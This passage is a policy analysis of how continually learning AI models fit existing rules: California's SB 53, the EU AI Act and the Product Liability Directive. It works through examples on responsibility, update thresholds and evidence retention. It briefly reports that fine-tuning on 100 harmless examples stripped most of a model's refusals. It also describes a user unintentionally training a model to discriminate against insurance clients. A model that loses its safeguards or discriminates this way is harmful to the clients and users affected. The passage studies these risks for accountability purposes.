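Even an update carried out as planned can make another system less safe. CERRE describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the scores to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. A planned update improves the first system's accuracy for elderly patients but changes what its scores mean. The second system, though unchanged, may then raise alarms at the wrong times. Testing the updated system alone would not reveal this problem.

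### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models. It defines these as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. When a developer deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, it must publish a transparency report that includes the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

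The law requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a model has changed enough to need a new report, but it doesn't define a substantial modification. A developer that judged each five-hour update separately might never publish another report, however much the model changed over a year. Measuring the total change since the last report would prevent this, but the law doesn't explicitly require it.

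SB 53's computing threshold takes some account of continual learning, because it counts the computing that a developer uses for later training as well as for the original run. A model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train and 10^22 more for each update would reach the threshold of 10^26 after 1,000 updates, or about seven months at nearly five updates a day. But in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) warns that the computing power used in training will become a less reliable guide to a model's abilities if the model gains new ones in use. Computing power is also a poor measure of what a model has learned, since training on 100 harmless examples was enough to remove most of one model's refusals.

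Under SB 53, the developer has the same duties whether harmful behaviour came from its own data or from users. But the law's risk assessments concern catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so racist output and insecure code would usually fall outside them. After an incident, officials could compare the developer's published reports with its framework and read the incident report, which is normally due within 15 days. The law doesn't require developers to save old checkpoints or the user data that changed the model.

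### Who is responsible for what users taught the model

Wilf-Townsend, a law professor, describes a model whose developer has taken effective steps to prevent racial discrimination. A software company adapts it for insurers. An insurance agent then uses it over a long period and unintentionally trains it to discriminate against clients. The agent caused the change but may not have known how to detect it. The developer has the most expertise but didn't control what the model learned. The software company is somewhere in between.

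Wilf-Townsend argues that continual learning would shift control from AI companies to users who know much less about the technology. This would weaken rules that focus on developers' behavior before release or on the original model. Regulators might monitor each user's copy instead, but this could seriously invade users' privacy. Wilf-Townsend sees a strong case for holding users responsible if they deliberately train a model to break the law, but these users may be hard to find or unable to pay for the damage.

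His argument is strongest when a user trains a private copy on their own computer. With a shared model, the company still chooses the reward, filters the data and releases each checkpoint, so it keeps most of the control even though users supply the data. A company that hosts private adapters can also test them and limit what they learn, so its argument that users alone are to blame is weak.

Under the AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The European Union's 2026 amendments specify the help that the previous provider must then give, including technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. The previous provider owes no such help if it clearly ruled out high-risk uses. These rules suit a company that deliberately retrains a model. They are much less clear about whether an insurance agent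 "modifies" a system by using it normally while software that somebody else designed changes the weights. CERRE also finds that the person who modifies a system has no direct duty to tell the original provider, and an agent who hadn't noticed the change couldn't report it.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive deals with learning more directly, requiring courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective. It applies to products, including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers can't avoid liability simply because a defect appeared after the sale if it came from software still under their control. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but discrimination alone is not enough for a claim, so it would not help the insurance clients.

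To establish who caused the discrimination, an investigator would need the version that the software company delivered, the version that discriminated, and the data used to train the model between the two. Running both versions on the same insurance applications would show whether the behaviour had changed, and retraining without the agent's data would help show why. None of the three sets of rules clearly requires a company to keep all of this. Keeping it would mean storing clients' private files for longer, including those of the people the investigation was meant to protect.
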